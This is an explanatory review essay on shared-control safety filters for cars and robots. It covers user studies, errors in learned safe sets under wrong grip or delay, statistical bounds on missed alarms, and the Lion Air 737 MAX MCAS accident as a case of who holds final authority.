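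The minimal-change filter altered the driver's command for 30.3% of the ten-minute session, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its changes were smaller. On a measure that combines steering, throttle and brake, each running from −1 to 1, the average change was 0.184 for the minimal-change filter and 0.305 for the last-resort filter. The average last-resort correction was therefore about 1.7 times as large as the average minimal-change correction if these figures cover only the moments when the filter intervened, or about 2.5 times as large if they cover the whole session.

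The table compares the minimal-change group with the other two groups in the ten-minute session.

| Measure | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | Less often, not significant |
| Collisions with the other car | Fewer, not significant | Fewer, not significant |
| Confidence in driving safely | Significantly higher | Higher, not significant |
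| Feeling of being in control | Lower, not significant | Significantly higher |
| Feeling of a smooth drive | Lower, not significant | Significantly higher |
| Overall satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

Drivers with the last-resort filter felt less in control than they had in their first session, even though it intervened for less of the time. This suggests that drivers care more about the size of corrections than their frequency. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the minimal-change filter also started earlier and stayed closer to the driver's actions, and nobody tested these features separately.

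The filters improved safety mostly by keeping drivers on the track. Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons why collisions did not fall significantly. They had not trained the filters against a hostile opponent, so neither filter could rule out a collision that the other car caused. Drivers also tended to overtake in unsuitable places, get past the other car and then leave the track because they were going too fast. The experiment counted these as track departures, which may have hidden some of the danger from the other car.

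The researchers conclude that their filter does not reduce the driver's sense of control compared with no filter, but their experiment was too small to rule out a modest reduction. The unassisted group gave the highest average rating for control. Even without correcting for multiple comparisons, a standard test with groups of 29 and 25 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation.

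### What the arrows and the questionnaire leave open

Each filter showed its corrections as arrows on the screen, horizontal for steering and vertical for throttle or braking.

Both filters drew their arrows by the same rule, so the presence of arrows alone cannot explain why drivers preferred one filter to the other. But no group drove with only a filter or only arrows, so the higher satisfaction compared with unassisted driving could come partly from the arrows, which also showed drivers that they were braking too late or steering too little. The arrows may also have helped one filter more than the other, since drivers can more easily follow a small arrow that grows than a large one that appears at the last moment. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that such cues may change drivers' behaviour in unintended ways.

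After the ten-minute session, participants rated whether the AI assistant was trustworthy, competent, predictable and easy to understand. These ratings also need careful interpretation, because the unassisted group answered the same questions despite having had no assistant. Drivers with the minimal-change filter rated the assistant significantly more trustworthy and competent than the unassisted group did. Ratings from drivers with the last-resort filter fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group's.

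Each quality had one positive and one negative statement, so consistent participants would agree with one and disagree with the other. The researchers checked this with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency for which 0.7 is a common minimum. Sense of control, smoothness and satisfaction met this minimum, trustworthiness was just below it at 0.683, and predictability scored only 0.175. The finding that drivers considered the last-resort filter less predictable than no filter is therefore weak evidence, although it fits the idea that sudden takeovers surprise people.

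### Less work and more speed in a maze

Chaubey and colleagues measured workload. Their 66 participants used a joystick to guide a small round robot through a simulated maze with five obstacles. Four goals appeared one after another, and participants had to reach them as quickly as possible. The joystick controlled acceleration, so the robot coasted when they let go. If it hit an obstacle, it went back to the start or the last goal reached. More than three quarters of the participants rarely used a joystick.

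Everyone did the task with and without the constraint-aware controller, which makes the smallest change that keeps the robot safe. One group started with the controller and the other without. Participants practiced for two minutes before each timed run.

Nobody hit an obstacle with the controller on. Participants finished significantly faster with it, even though the researchers had subtracted the time lost to collisions from the unassisted results. One participant explained that they took a slower, more cautious route without help and a shorter, more aggressive one with it.

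After each run, participants filled in a version of NASA's Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. With the controller, they reported significantly less mental and physical demand, effort and frustration, and felt more successful. They also felt less rushed, but this difference was less certain and did not hold when the researchers analysed the two groups separately.

The evidence on trust and control is thinner because each was measured with a single statement. For trust, participants rated "I felt safe avoiding obstacles", and they agreed significantly more when the controller was on. But someone can feel safe in a simulated maze without being willing to rely on the controller where a crash would matter. For control, participants rated whether the robot accurately followed their actions, and they agreed more when the controller could change those actions than when it could not.

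A likely explanation is that beginners judged the robot by where they wanted it to go, and without help it often coasted past that point. Participants also knew which run had the controller, so their expectations could have influenced their judgment. The experiment tested only one kind of filter, so it shows that people preferred this help to none, but not that they preferred it because the filter made the smallest possible change to their commands.

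### Remote driving with a real vehicle

Of the three experiments, only the one in Anderson's Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Constraint-Based Navigation for Safe, Shared Control of Ground Vehicles* (2013), used a real machine that could hit something. Twenty people aged 20 to 51, most of them in technical jobs such as engineering and programming, remotely drove a utility vehicle from indoors across a field with 35 barrels. Their video arrived half a second late and froze at random for up to two seconds.

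The software on the vehicle planned a route within a safe corridor between the barrels. It took a larger share of the steering as staying in the corridor became harder. The operators always controlled the speed. Anderson tested all four combinations of shared steering on or off and feedback on or off. The feedback drew the corridor on the video and showed the difference between the operator's steering and the vehicle's. When the software shared the steering, operators also felt a force on the steering wheel.

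Each operator came for three rounds, about a week apart, and drove each configuration five times per round in random order. That gave 1,200 runs, of which 960 counted toward a score. The score added ten seconds for each collision, and the best three operators won gift certificates worth $50 to $150.

| Average | Without shared steering | With shared steering |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per run | 0.41 | 0.11 |
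| Speed | 1.36 m/s | 1.72 m/s |
| Time to cross the course | 47.0 s | 35.4 s |
| Reaction time in a second task | 0.78 s | 0.69 s |
| Wrong responses in the second task, per run | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Collisions per run fell by 72%. The thesis also reports a 78% reduction for shared steering plus feedback compared with neither. Runs were shorter, which left less time for collisions, but collisions per minute of driving still fell by about 64%. The remaining collisions had several causes, including blind spots in the vehicle's sensors. Some operators also drove too fast for the vehicle to turn its wheels in time to miss a barrel, and the software could not slow it down.

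The second task measured workload. A box on the screen changed colour about every two seconds, and operators had to press a button when it turned red but not when it turned blue. With shared steering they reacted about 12% faster, or 8.7% according to the thesis's abstract, but pressed the button more often when they should not have. Anderson suggests that they had more attention to spare. They may also have become less careful, which weakens the evidence that their workload was lower.

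Operators rated their control over the vehicle 12% higher with shared steering, although the software held 43% of the steering authority on average when feedback was also on. Their confidence that the vehicle would do the right thing rose by 44%. Anderson says operators felt more in control because the method rules out only unsafe areas, which they would not want to enter anyway.

This experiment varied feedback separately from shared steering, so their effects can be distinguished, which the racing study did not allow. Feedback did not significantly change collisions, speed or reaction time. It increased people's sense of control by 8%, but mainly when they had no help with the steering. With shared steering on, adding feedback slightly lowered their confidence in the vehicle. Anderson thinks some operators mistook the force on the wheel for an order. The arrows in the racing study involved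 no force, so this result does not show how much they contributed.

The thesis's significance tests treat the 960 scored runs as independent, although they came from only 20 people. One person's runs tend to be similar, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest. This probably doesn't change the conclusion about collisions, because the fall was large, but it could matter for smaller effects such as reaction time.

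### Why the sense of control differed

| | Racing simulator | Maze | Remote vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 83 students and staff | 66, mostly students and engineers | 20, mostly in technical jobs |
| Comparison | Separate groups | Each person with and without help | Each person in all four configurations |
| Time with help | 10 minutes | 2 minutes of practice and one timed run | About 18 minutes over three weekly rounds |
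| Sense of control, compared with no help | No significant difference | Higher | Higher |
| Workload | Not measured | Lower in a questionnaire | Faster but less accurate in a second task |
| Cost of a collision | The car restarted from a standstill | The robot went back to an earlier point | A ten-second penalty |

Assistance increased people's sense of control in the maze and on the field, but not on the racetrack, most plausibly because the groups differed in how much control they had without it. The racing drivers' steering wheel responded immediately, so a filter could only reduce their control. The remote operators steered using delayed and sometimes frozen video, and most of the people in the maze were unused to a joystick. For both of these groups, a vehicle that avoided obstacles by itself may have gone where they wanted more often than one that followed their commands exactly.

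If this explanation is right, results from remote driving will not carry over to skilled drivers in ordinary cars, or vice versa. A filter that annoys a racing driver might be welcome to someone steering remotely over a poor connection. Nobody has tested the same filter on both groups.

With the added safety, people moved faster in the maze and on the field. In the racing simulator, drivers with the minimal-change filter had the best average lap time, just under three minutes, but the difference was not significant. Going faster is reasonable if the filter works, but it leaves less time to recover if the filter fails. On the field, the operators' higher speed caused some of the remaining collisions.

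No participant in these experiments could be hurt, and none was a professional operator, unlike the airline pilots in the display studies. People who risk only a restart or a time penalty may accept a late intervention more readily than they would at full speed on a public road. They may also test the limits more often, which would explain why a filter had to correct racing drivers up to 30% of the time.

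### Driving after the help is gone

If a driver brakes too late and the filter stops the car in time, the driver may conclude that they braked early enough. Oh and colleagues added the final unassisted session to look for this kind of over-reliance.

The group without a filter improved its average lap time from session to session. Both groups with a filter were fastest while it was on and slowed down once it was off, ending up slightly slower than the group without one. None of these differences was significant. The researchers used only each person's final lap in a session, so they judged skill from a single lap of about three minutes.

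Even a significant difference would not have proved over-reliance. When the last session began, the unassisted group had driven without a filter for fifteen minutes and the others for only five, so the others could have been slower because they had less practice driving without one. To separate the two explanations, a study would need another group that practised without a filter for only five minutes and then rested.

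The maze experiment gave a stronger hint of what Chaubey and colleagues call a potential reliance on the controller. People who started with the controller took longer in their later unassisted run than others took when they started without help, even though practice in the same maze should have made them faster. Starting without help did not slow people's later runs with the controller.

On the field, operators generally got faster in every configuration over the three rounds. Their steering became steadier with shared steering and no feedback, and slightly less steady without shared steering. Anderson calls these trends only suggestive. The configurations came in random order, so everyone practised with and without help on the same day. The experiment therefore cannot show whether help weakened their ability to drive alone.

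*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) made unassisted skill its main outcome. In a simulator, 30 people raced and 30 parked. For each task, ten people practised alone and ten practised with blended control, 80% of it from the automation. The other ten practised with a method that steers learners toward situations where help currently makes a large difference to their results, then reduces the help there so that they can learn from their own actions.

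After two practice laps, drivers who used the learning method improved their unassisted lap time about five times as much as those who used the blend. Drivers who practised alone improved even more, but their driving became less smooth and less like an expert's than the learning group's, and they had about twice as many collisions during practice. In parking, the learning method gave the largest gains, mainly when people started from angles they had not practised, though the blend prevented more collisions during practice.

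Another simulator study, *Cyber Racing Coach* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), likewise found that drivers learned racing better with steering forces that faded as they improved than with constant help or unassisted practice.

These results show that the design of the help affects what people learn, but they do not show that a safety filter harms learning as much as an 80% blend does. A filter leaves the driver's command unchanged while the car is well inside the safe set, so the driver still practises most of the task. But the driver misses experience of the boundary, which they would need if the filter failed. Srivastava and colleagues tested people within about an hour and call for longer studies of whether the skills last.

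### Whether people would keep using a filter

Satisfaction after ten minutes does not reliably predict whether someone will keep a system switched on. Oh and colleagues mention lane-keeping systems that effectively keep cars in their lane but bounce them between the markings, so some drivers turn them off. Participants could not switch the help off in any of the three experiments, so none measured whether people would choose to keep it on.

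Average ratings can also hide disagreement. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* reports a study in which ten people in virtual reality used a robot arm to move cubes through clutter. They tried three levels of collision avoidance, each with and without automation that guided the arm toward the cubes. Some preferred having neither guidance nor collision avoidance, while others preferred guidance with a control barrier function. The fewest collisions occurred with the barrier function alone, which neither group preferred. Differences in workload between pairs of configurations were not significant, as one would expect with so few people.

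How people feel about an intervention also depends on whether they think it is right. In the driving simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the automation steered toward a motorcycle without warning once in every assisted drive, and 24 drivers had to correct it. The more a driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood what they wanted. Drivers also said resistance at the wheel reduced their control, while gentle guidance that matched their intentions had a positive effect. The researchers describe this as preliminary evidence from a small and uniform group. In the racing and maze experiments, the help was seldom wrong, so the high ratings there do not predict how people would feel after a few bad corrections.

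None of these 2026 studies repeats the racing or maze experiment, and apparently no other study does either. There is reasonable evidence that, in short sessions without danger, people prefer small, early corrections to sudden takeovers, and that people with poor control of a machine welcome help. That evidence comes from sessions with frequent corrections, whereas an ordinary driver might go months without one. By then the driver may have forgotten what a correction feels like, or may have come to depend on the filter without noticing. A study of these effects would have to follow drivers for months in their own cars, let them switch the filter off, and record when they did.

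## When the computed safe set is wrong

In the racing and maze experiments, the filters controlled the same simulated car and robot they were designed for. On a real road, the surface, vehicle and communication link can differ from the model used to compute the safe set, and the safety guarantee then no longer holds.

Suppose the braking car's software is set for a deceleration of 6 m/s², but the road is slippery and allows only 3 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 66.7 m instead of 33.3 m. A last-resort filter starts braking 33.3 m from the wall, and even though it brakes as hard as the road allows, the car hits the wall at 14.1 m/s. The minimal-change filter with γ = 1 per second first slows the car 53.3 m from the wall, where even full braking would end in an impact at 8.9 m/s.

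Delay has a similar effect. If 0.3 s pass between the decision to brake and the start of braking, the car covers another 6 m, so it needs 39.3 m even on a dry road. If a last-resort filter ignores this delay, the car hits the wall at 8.5 m/s. With the delay and the slippery road together, the car needs 72.7 m, more than twice the distance the software calculated.

A designer can include weaker brakes and a delay in the calculation, but must first decide how weak and how long. Grip is especially hard to know in advance. Ojala (2026) explains in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that a car can generally observe the available friction only at the limit of its tyres' grip. The friction coefficient μ is the largest force a tyre can exert along the road, divided by the load on the tyre. It limits braking to about μ times the acceleration due to gravity, so a maximum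 deceleration of 6 m/s² corresponds to a μ of 0.61, and 3 m/s² to 0.31. A driver who brakes gently at 2 m/s² gets almost the same response on a road with either value.

Ojala's method analyses a drive after it has ended. It keeps only the moments when a tyre slipped strongly, calculates μ at those points and fits a continuous curve along the route. In simulation, this was more accurate than common methods that estimate μ during the drive. Cars could share the resulting friction maps, so that the next driver's software can account for a slippery bend before the car reaches it, provided the weather has not changed.

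### One safe set for many roads

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured what happens when a filter assumes the wrong grip. They trained one neural network to estimate the value function for many tracks and surfaces. Its inputs include the car's motion, the track edges over the next 254 m, the assumed grip and the strength of the disturbance to guard against. The software can therefore switch to a different grip or track without computing a new set.

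The margin function is the distance from the car's centre of gravity to the nearer edge of the track. At each step, a minimal-change filter chooses from 129 candidate commands. If none meets the filter's safety condition, a learned recovery controller takes over.

In simulation, a deliberately badly tuned controller left the track on every run without the filter. With the filter given the correct grip, the car stayed on the track in every run, on 11 tracks not used in training and at grips from 0.4 to 2.0. At a grip of 0.92, it averaged 13.07 m/s using one set for all tracks, only slightly slower than the 13.16 m/s it averaged using sets computed separately for each track. A set computed only for a grip of 0.92 failed in every run at grips of 0.4 and 0.6.

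The researchers then gave the filter wrong values for grip. They tested 81 combinations of true and assumed grip between 0.52 and 1.32, running each one 30 times.

| True grip | Assumed grip | Error | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 too low | 40% |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | None | 0% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 0.20 too high | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.20 too low | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.20 too high | 73% |

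The filter tolerated errors of about 0.10 in the grip estimate, which correspond to roughly 1 m/s² of braking. At a true grip of 0.92, errors of 0.30 in either direction made the car leave the track in about 90% of runs.

If the estimate of grip is too high, the computed safe set is too large and the filter intervenes too little. Low estimates failed as well, which is more surprising. A filter that underestimates the brakes of a car approaching a wall only stops it early, but on a track, turning too much can be as dangerous as turning too little. Sahin and colleagues explain that the filter acts as though grip were scarce, and that its cautious commands can themselves take the car off the track. This is likely because a car with more grip turns more sharply than the model predicts for the same steering angle. The states in a smaller set may all be safe, but only if the filter's commands suit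 the real car.

High estimates did far more harm than low ones on the slippery surface, so a designer who is unsure should choose a slightly low estimate. Another precaution is to calculate the value for grips within 10% of the estimate and use the lowest result. This also prevented every failure, and lowered the average speed on new tracks from 13.07 to 12.66 m/s. The range was centred on the true grip in those runs, so they show how much the precaution reduces speed, but not how large an error in the estimate it can handle.

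### A driver who tried to leave the track

The researchers also installed the filter in a full-size electric car on a dry, closed test area. They told a professional driver to try to drive out of an oval course. The driver reached 20.8 m/s and accelerations of about 1 g, close to the tyres' limit, and the car stayed within the boundaries in every session.

The filter changed the driver's command 84.1% of the time while the car was moving. It intervened 99% of the time near the boundary of the safe set and 15% of the time in the safest tenth of the states. When it intervened near the boundary, the applied steering was in the driver's direction only 12% to 37% of the time, so the filter often reversed the driver's steering. The driver kept trying to leave the course, much like Matni and Oishi's opponent, so these figures do not predict how often the filter would correct an ordinary driver.

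The driver repeated the test with assumed grips of 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00, on a surface where the researchers had identified a grip of 0.92. The car stayed within the boundaries each time. But all four values lie within the range that caused no failures in simulation, where the first failures occurred at 0.72 and 1.12. The researchers did not test those two values on the car, or drive it on a wet or icy surface.

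The measured accelerations also differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s² in some directions. The car still stayed on the course, which is encouraging, but the filter used a model with errors that the grip setting does not describe.

The filter only keeps the car's centre of gravity between the track edges, so a car 1.9 m wide can count as safe when its centre is 0.5 m inside the edge and its outer wheels are already over the line. The calculation does not cover rolling over, hot brakes or worn tyres. Sahin and colleagues call their learned set uncertified because they offer test results but no proof or statistical bound on its errors. The car drove on only two courses, one oval and one bean-shaped.

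### Commands that arrive late

In remote driving, the operator's commands are out of date when they reach the vehicle. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) cites evidence that longer delays worsen operators' performance and awareness, and identifies the varying delay of mobile networks as a key obstacle.

*Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay-Compensated Safety Filtering* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compensates for delayed commands. The vehicle normally drives itself. When it predicts danger, it alerts a remote driver, who takes over. The vehicle then estimates what the driver is commanding now and passes that estimate through a minimal-change filter.

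The first stage does not model the driver. If u is the driver's command, p the predicted command and τ the delay, it uses

p′(t) = u′(t − τ) + k₁[u′(t − τ) − p′(t − τ)] + k₂[u(t − τ) − p(t − τ)]

where a prime marks a rate of change and k₁ and k₂ are fixed gains. The prediction changes at the rate at which the received command was changing, plus two corrections for how wrong the earlier prediction turned out to be. Suppose the delay is 0.2 s and the driver turns the steering wheel steadily at 50° per second. The received angle is always 10° behind, but the prediction gradually closes this gap.

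Prediction from past commands cannot make up for the delay when the driver makes a sudden decision. If the driver slams on the brakes, the command takes 0.2 s to reach the vehicle, which travels 4 m in that time at 20 m/s. The safety filter can recover that distance because it runs on the vehicle and can brake before the driver's command arrives.

The filter uses a hand-designed barrier function to keep the vehicle outside an ellipse around each nearby car. To do this, it must predict how much the vehicle will speed up or slow down for a given pedal position, and its simplified engine model is sometimes wrong. A disturbance observer, a small program that compares the vehicle's actual change in speed with the predicted one, estimates the error and passes it to the filter. If the vehicle slowed by only 3 m/s² under braking when the model predicted 6 m/s², the observer would treat the 3 m/s²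 difference as a disturbance.

In the first simulator test, a driver approached a slower car at full throttle without steering. With the observer, the filter braked in time. Without it, the filter also braked, but the vehicle entered the forbidden ellipse because the engine model was inaccurate. In both runs, the researchers heavily penalized changes to the steering. When they weighted steering and throttle equally, the filter steered around the slower car, although the driver had not asked it to.

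The second test used a winding road, random traffic and a constant command delay of 0.2 s. In the published part of the run, the vehicle issued an alert at 22.7 s, and the driver took over 0.2 s later but did not brake promptly. The filter intervened and kept the vehicle outside the ellipses. The predicted commands tracked the driver's actual ones. The test did not include a comparison run without the prediction, so it does not show how much the prediction contributed to safety.

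The observer cannot solve the braking car's problem on a slippery road. It can detect that the brakes are weak only once the car is braking, by which time it may be too late for early braking to help. It also cannot increase the tyres' grip. Zhang and colleagues assume in their proof that the filter can always apply the command it calculates, but the optimisation as printed sets no limits on pedal position or steering rate.

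Their design also doesn't account for video delay. When the operator sees a picture that is 0.2 s old, the vehicle has already moved 4 m. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a test with a one-tenth-scale vehicle over a real 4G network with varying delay. According to the paper, disturbances during the delay can severely degrade predictions because the software receives data about them only afterwards.

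### Warnings with a bound on missed alarms

Zhang and colleagues also calibrated the alerts that summon the remote driver. A neural network predicts where nearby vehicles will go, and the software calculates how close they will come. Because the predictions contain errors, the software compares each new prediction with recorded cases in which another vehicle actually came too close.

Suppose there are 99 such cases and the designer sets the warning threshold ε to 0.05. The software stays silent only if at least 95 of the 99 had a smaller predicted distance than the new situation. If the new situation comes from the same mix as the recorded ones, the chance of missing a real danger is at most

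ε + 1/(number of dangerous cases + 1)

which here is 0.06, or 6%. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. Its strength is that it works with any predictor, however poor. A poor predictor simply leads to more alerts.

The bound does not limit false alarms. A system that warned constantly would never miss a danger, but its operator would soon ignore it. The condition that new situations come from the same mix as the recorded ones is also hard to meet. The researchers met it by generating random scenes in one simulator, but a real vehicle would encounter roads and drivers missing from the recordings.

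### Checking a learned set with simulated runs

A similar calculation can test a learned safe set before anyone relies on it. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N random states from the set, simulate the machine from each one and count the k runs that fail. With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe share of the set is at most ε if

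Σ C(N,i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i = 0 to k

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. For example, 688 runs without a failure give 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of the set is unsafe. With one failure, the same statement takes 920 runs.

The formula also helps interpret smaller tests. Sahin and colleagues had no failures in 30 runs at each matched grip, which gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate at any single grip is below about 10%.

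Allowing a few failures can make the certified set much larger. In a problem with three vehicles and nine state variables, Lin and Bansal increased the set's volume from 0.56 to 0.81 by lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974%. This made the permitted unsafe share 26 times as large, up from 0.001% to 0.026%.

Smith and colleagues start with a cautious set and try to recover the safe states it excludes without loosening the whole set. During operation, their method simulates runs from a small region around the nearest point on the set's boundary. If a run fails, the method shrinks the region to exclude that run's starting state and tests again. In simulated drone races, this allowed more successful overtaking.

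Such checks measure how well the network has solved the equations it was given. The simulated runs use the same model of the machine, so a set that assumes 6 m/s² of braking can pass with no failures and still be wrong on a road that allows only 3 m/s². The percentage also depends on which test states the designer picks. A driver who often approaches the boundary, where a small error in the value matters most, may meet the unsafe states more often than random sampling suggests.

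### Correcting the set during the drive

Weekly and Bayen recompute the set many times per second, but this does not help if the software uses the wrong value for grip. The software also has to detect when its predictions are failing.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compare the safety value predicted for each command with the value calculated one step later. Ordinary conformal prediction does not apply here, because each state on a drive depends on the one before. Their filter therefore adjusts its caution continually, using

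αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the error rate the designer accepts, λ sets how fast the filter adapts, and err is 1 when the later value falls below the predicted range and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ makes the filter more cautious. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, one error lowers αₜ by 0.095 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.005, so 19 correct predictions offset one error.

Over a long drive, the error rate approaches 5% or less. This guarantee is weaker than a safe set normally provides, because the errors can occur at any time and a single one at 20 m/s could cause a crash. The filter also checks the learned value function only against itself, so it can miss an error that stays the same from one step to the next. In two simulated driving tasks, the method still led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold.

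In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) describe a safety filter that compares predictions with sensor readings. The larger the recent errors, the wider the range of states the filter treats as possible, and it acts on the lowest safety value in that range. In simulation and on hardware, this significantly reduced failures compared with earlier learned filters, while the robots still completed their tasks. In the braking car, such a method could detect weak brakes as soon as the driver braked hard, but it would have no evidence of them until then.

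### When the set rules out competent driving

A filter whose missed dangers are limited can still refuse safe commands. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a way to measure such refusals in filters that work from camera images. A neural network condenses each image into a short list of numbers. A safe and an unsafe situation may produce nearly the same numbers, and a filter that cannot tell them apart has to treat both as unsafe.

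Mootz and colleagues group examples with similar situations and commands, then count the safe examples that share a group with an unsafe one. If 200 of 1,000 safe examples do, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least 20% of the safe commands to reject every unsafe one. They tested three designs in a visual navigation task. The design with a separate network trained only to recognise safety refused the fewest safe commands and reached the most goals.

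Designers can also check a filter against recorded human driving. If competent drivers regularly enter states that the filter classifies as unsafe, its assumptions are probably too strict. For example, a filter that treated the car ahead as a wall would require a gap of 33.3 m at 20 m/s, but a driver following at 20 m can often stop in time because the car ahead also needs distance to stop. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analyzed 14.3 million data points from real traffic and found that just over half of the drivers strictly followed a formal safe-distance rule, while most of the others deviated only slightly. A filter that enforced the rule exactly would correct almost half of the drivers.

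Chou, Gibson and colleagues (2021) used human data in this way in *Reachability Analysis for FollowerStopper* and found the opposite problem. FollowerStopper is a controller that follows another car smoothly enough to calm stop-and-go traffic. Earlier road tests had only reached 8 m/s. The researchers computed the states from which the controller would avoid a collision whatever the car ahead did within set limits, and compared them with more than 1,100 miles of one person's recorded driving at speeds up to 30 m/s.

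All the human data lay inside the safe set. But in simulations behind the recorded cars, FollowerStopper followed at about 5 m at low speed and also kept a short gap at high speed, where the human driver had left much more room. At 25 m/s, a car covers 5 m in 0.2 s. These short gaps were inside the safe set because it only required that the cars never touch.

Chou and colleagues then required a gap of at least 0.4 s of travel (8 m at 20 m/s), the shortest in the human data. The original controller was unsafe by this standard. They changed it to leave more room at higher speeds, and the new safe set still contained all the human data. A required gap of 1 s would have excluded some of the recorded driving.

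The comparison can show that a set is too strict but not that it is strict enough, because the driver may have been lucky at 0.4 s, which leaves little time to react. The researchers conclude that the new controller is theoretically as safe as a human driver, but their data come from one person. The researchers had also not yet tested the new version on a real vehicle. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) points out that reachability analysis alone cannot determine which definition of safety is appropriate. The appropriate definition depends partly on how much responsibility each driver has for avoiding a collision.

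### What to tell the operator

A display that draws one sharp boundary implies that the grip is known exactly. If the braking car is 40 m from the wall and could decelerate at anywhere from 3 to 6 m/s², the highest safe speed lies between 15.5 and 21.9 m/s. A speedometer could shade that range and mark only its upper end in red. Drivers might then treat the start of the shading as the limit, as van Geel and colleagues' pilots did with the orange area, and in this case they would be right to do so.

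Naming the assumption may be more useful than showing a range. A driver can see snow on the road before the tyres slip on it, so a label such as "dry road assumed" would let the driver notice and correct the error. The software should also report when its predictions fail, for example when the car slows by only half as much as expected, because the driver may otherwise keep relying on a filter that no longer has enough room to work.

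*LAVQA* (2025) proposes giving remote operators the probability that a chosen action, such as a lane change, will be collision-free when the vehicle carries it out after the delay. Operators find this hard to judge by eye. But being collision-free at that moment only means that the car is in the constraint set, so operators should instead be given the probability that it will be in the safe set.

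Operators also need to be told that an alert system misses up to 6% of dangers, since they could take the absence of an alert to mean that the road is clear. Zhang and colleagues showed that a driver can respond to an alert in a simulator, but they did not test how operators interpret the absence of one, or whether drivers brake earlier when they know that the grip estimate is doubtful.

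## Who should have final authority

A driver may want to overrule the filter because they know the grip estimate is wrong, or because they have not seen the wall. The software often cannot distinguish these cases, so the designer must decide in advance whose command applies when driver and automation disagree.

Designers can offer one of two opposite guarantees. With guaranteed correction, the automation can always replace the operator's command with a safe one, which is how a safety filter works. With guaranteed switch-off, the operator can always continue without the automation. Uzun and Yildiz build the second guarantee into what they call an arbitration control barrier function. An ordinary control barrier function needs some available command that keeps its value from falling too fast. An arbitration barrier b must meet that condition when the automation contributes nothing:

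b₀′ + α(b) ≥ 0

Here b₀′ is the rate at which b changes under the operator alone, and α(b) is the permitted rate of decrease. Zero assistance always meets the condition for every barrier. The software applies whichever assistance meets all the conditions and is closest to what the automation proposes. It therefore corrects the automation and leaves the operator's command unchanged.

The braking car example shows why one function usually cannot provide both guarantees. With its barrier function and γ = 1 per second, switching the automation off while the driver coasts at 20 m/s satisfies the barrier condition only if the gap is at least 53.3 m. A designer who wants switch-off to be possible everywhere must either assume that the driver will brake in time or limit something other than the distance to a crash.

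The argument for guaranteed correction is that people get distracted, react late and misjudge their braking distance. If the driver waits until 25 m from the wall to brake, the right to switch off the automation does not help. But the automation relies entirely on its sensors and model, and even an accurate safe set gives the wrong result if the software looks up the wrong state. If a faulty sensor reports a wall 30 m away when the motorway ahead is clear, the filter brakes fully, and a driver who can see a lorry close behind cannot release the brakes.

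### A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the crew's long struggle against a system called MCAS. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS turned the stabiliser to lower the nose whenever a sensor indicated a high angle of attack. MCAS followed a fixed rule and used no computed safe set, but the accident raised the same question of whether the crew or the automation should have final authority.

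MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, and that sensor read about 21° too high. MCAS lowered the nose 21 times in just over five minutes, and each time the crew raised it again with their trim switches. Releasing the switches reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later.

The captain then handed control to the first officer without mentioning the repeated trimming. The first officer trimmed only briefly and pulled on the control column instead, eventually with a force of 103 pounds (46 kg), above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds. Within 50 seconds the stabiliser had moved almost as far nose-down as it could go.

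Boeing limited how far each MCAS command could move the stabiliser, but not the total movement. During development it raised the limit per command from 0.6° to 2.5°. The stabiliser had 4.2° of nose-down travel, so two uncorrected commands were enough to use it up. Pilots can normally stop electric nose-down trim on the 737 by instinctively pulling back on the column, but Boeing disabled this function while MCAS was operating.

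The crew could still have switched off the electric trim with two cutout switches. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight did so, after 12 activations and about 3 minutes 40 seconds. But neither the manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS. The message that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which this one lacked. KNKT adds that the stabiliser kept stopping and restarting, whereas pilots train for continuous movement, and that other false warnings distracted the crew.

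MCAS was not the only cause of the Lion Air crash. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the investigation listed nine contributing factors. But after a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, the FAA (2020) found that the failure of a single sensor had set off MCAS in each accident. The redesigned system uses both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. It also stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the nose. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew completes a procedure. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made the changes binding.

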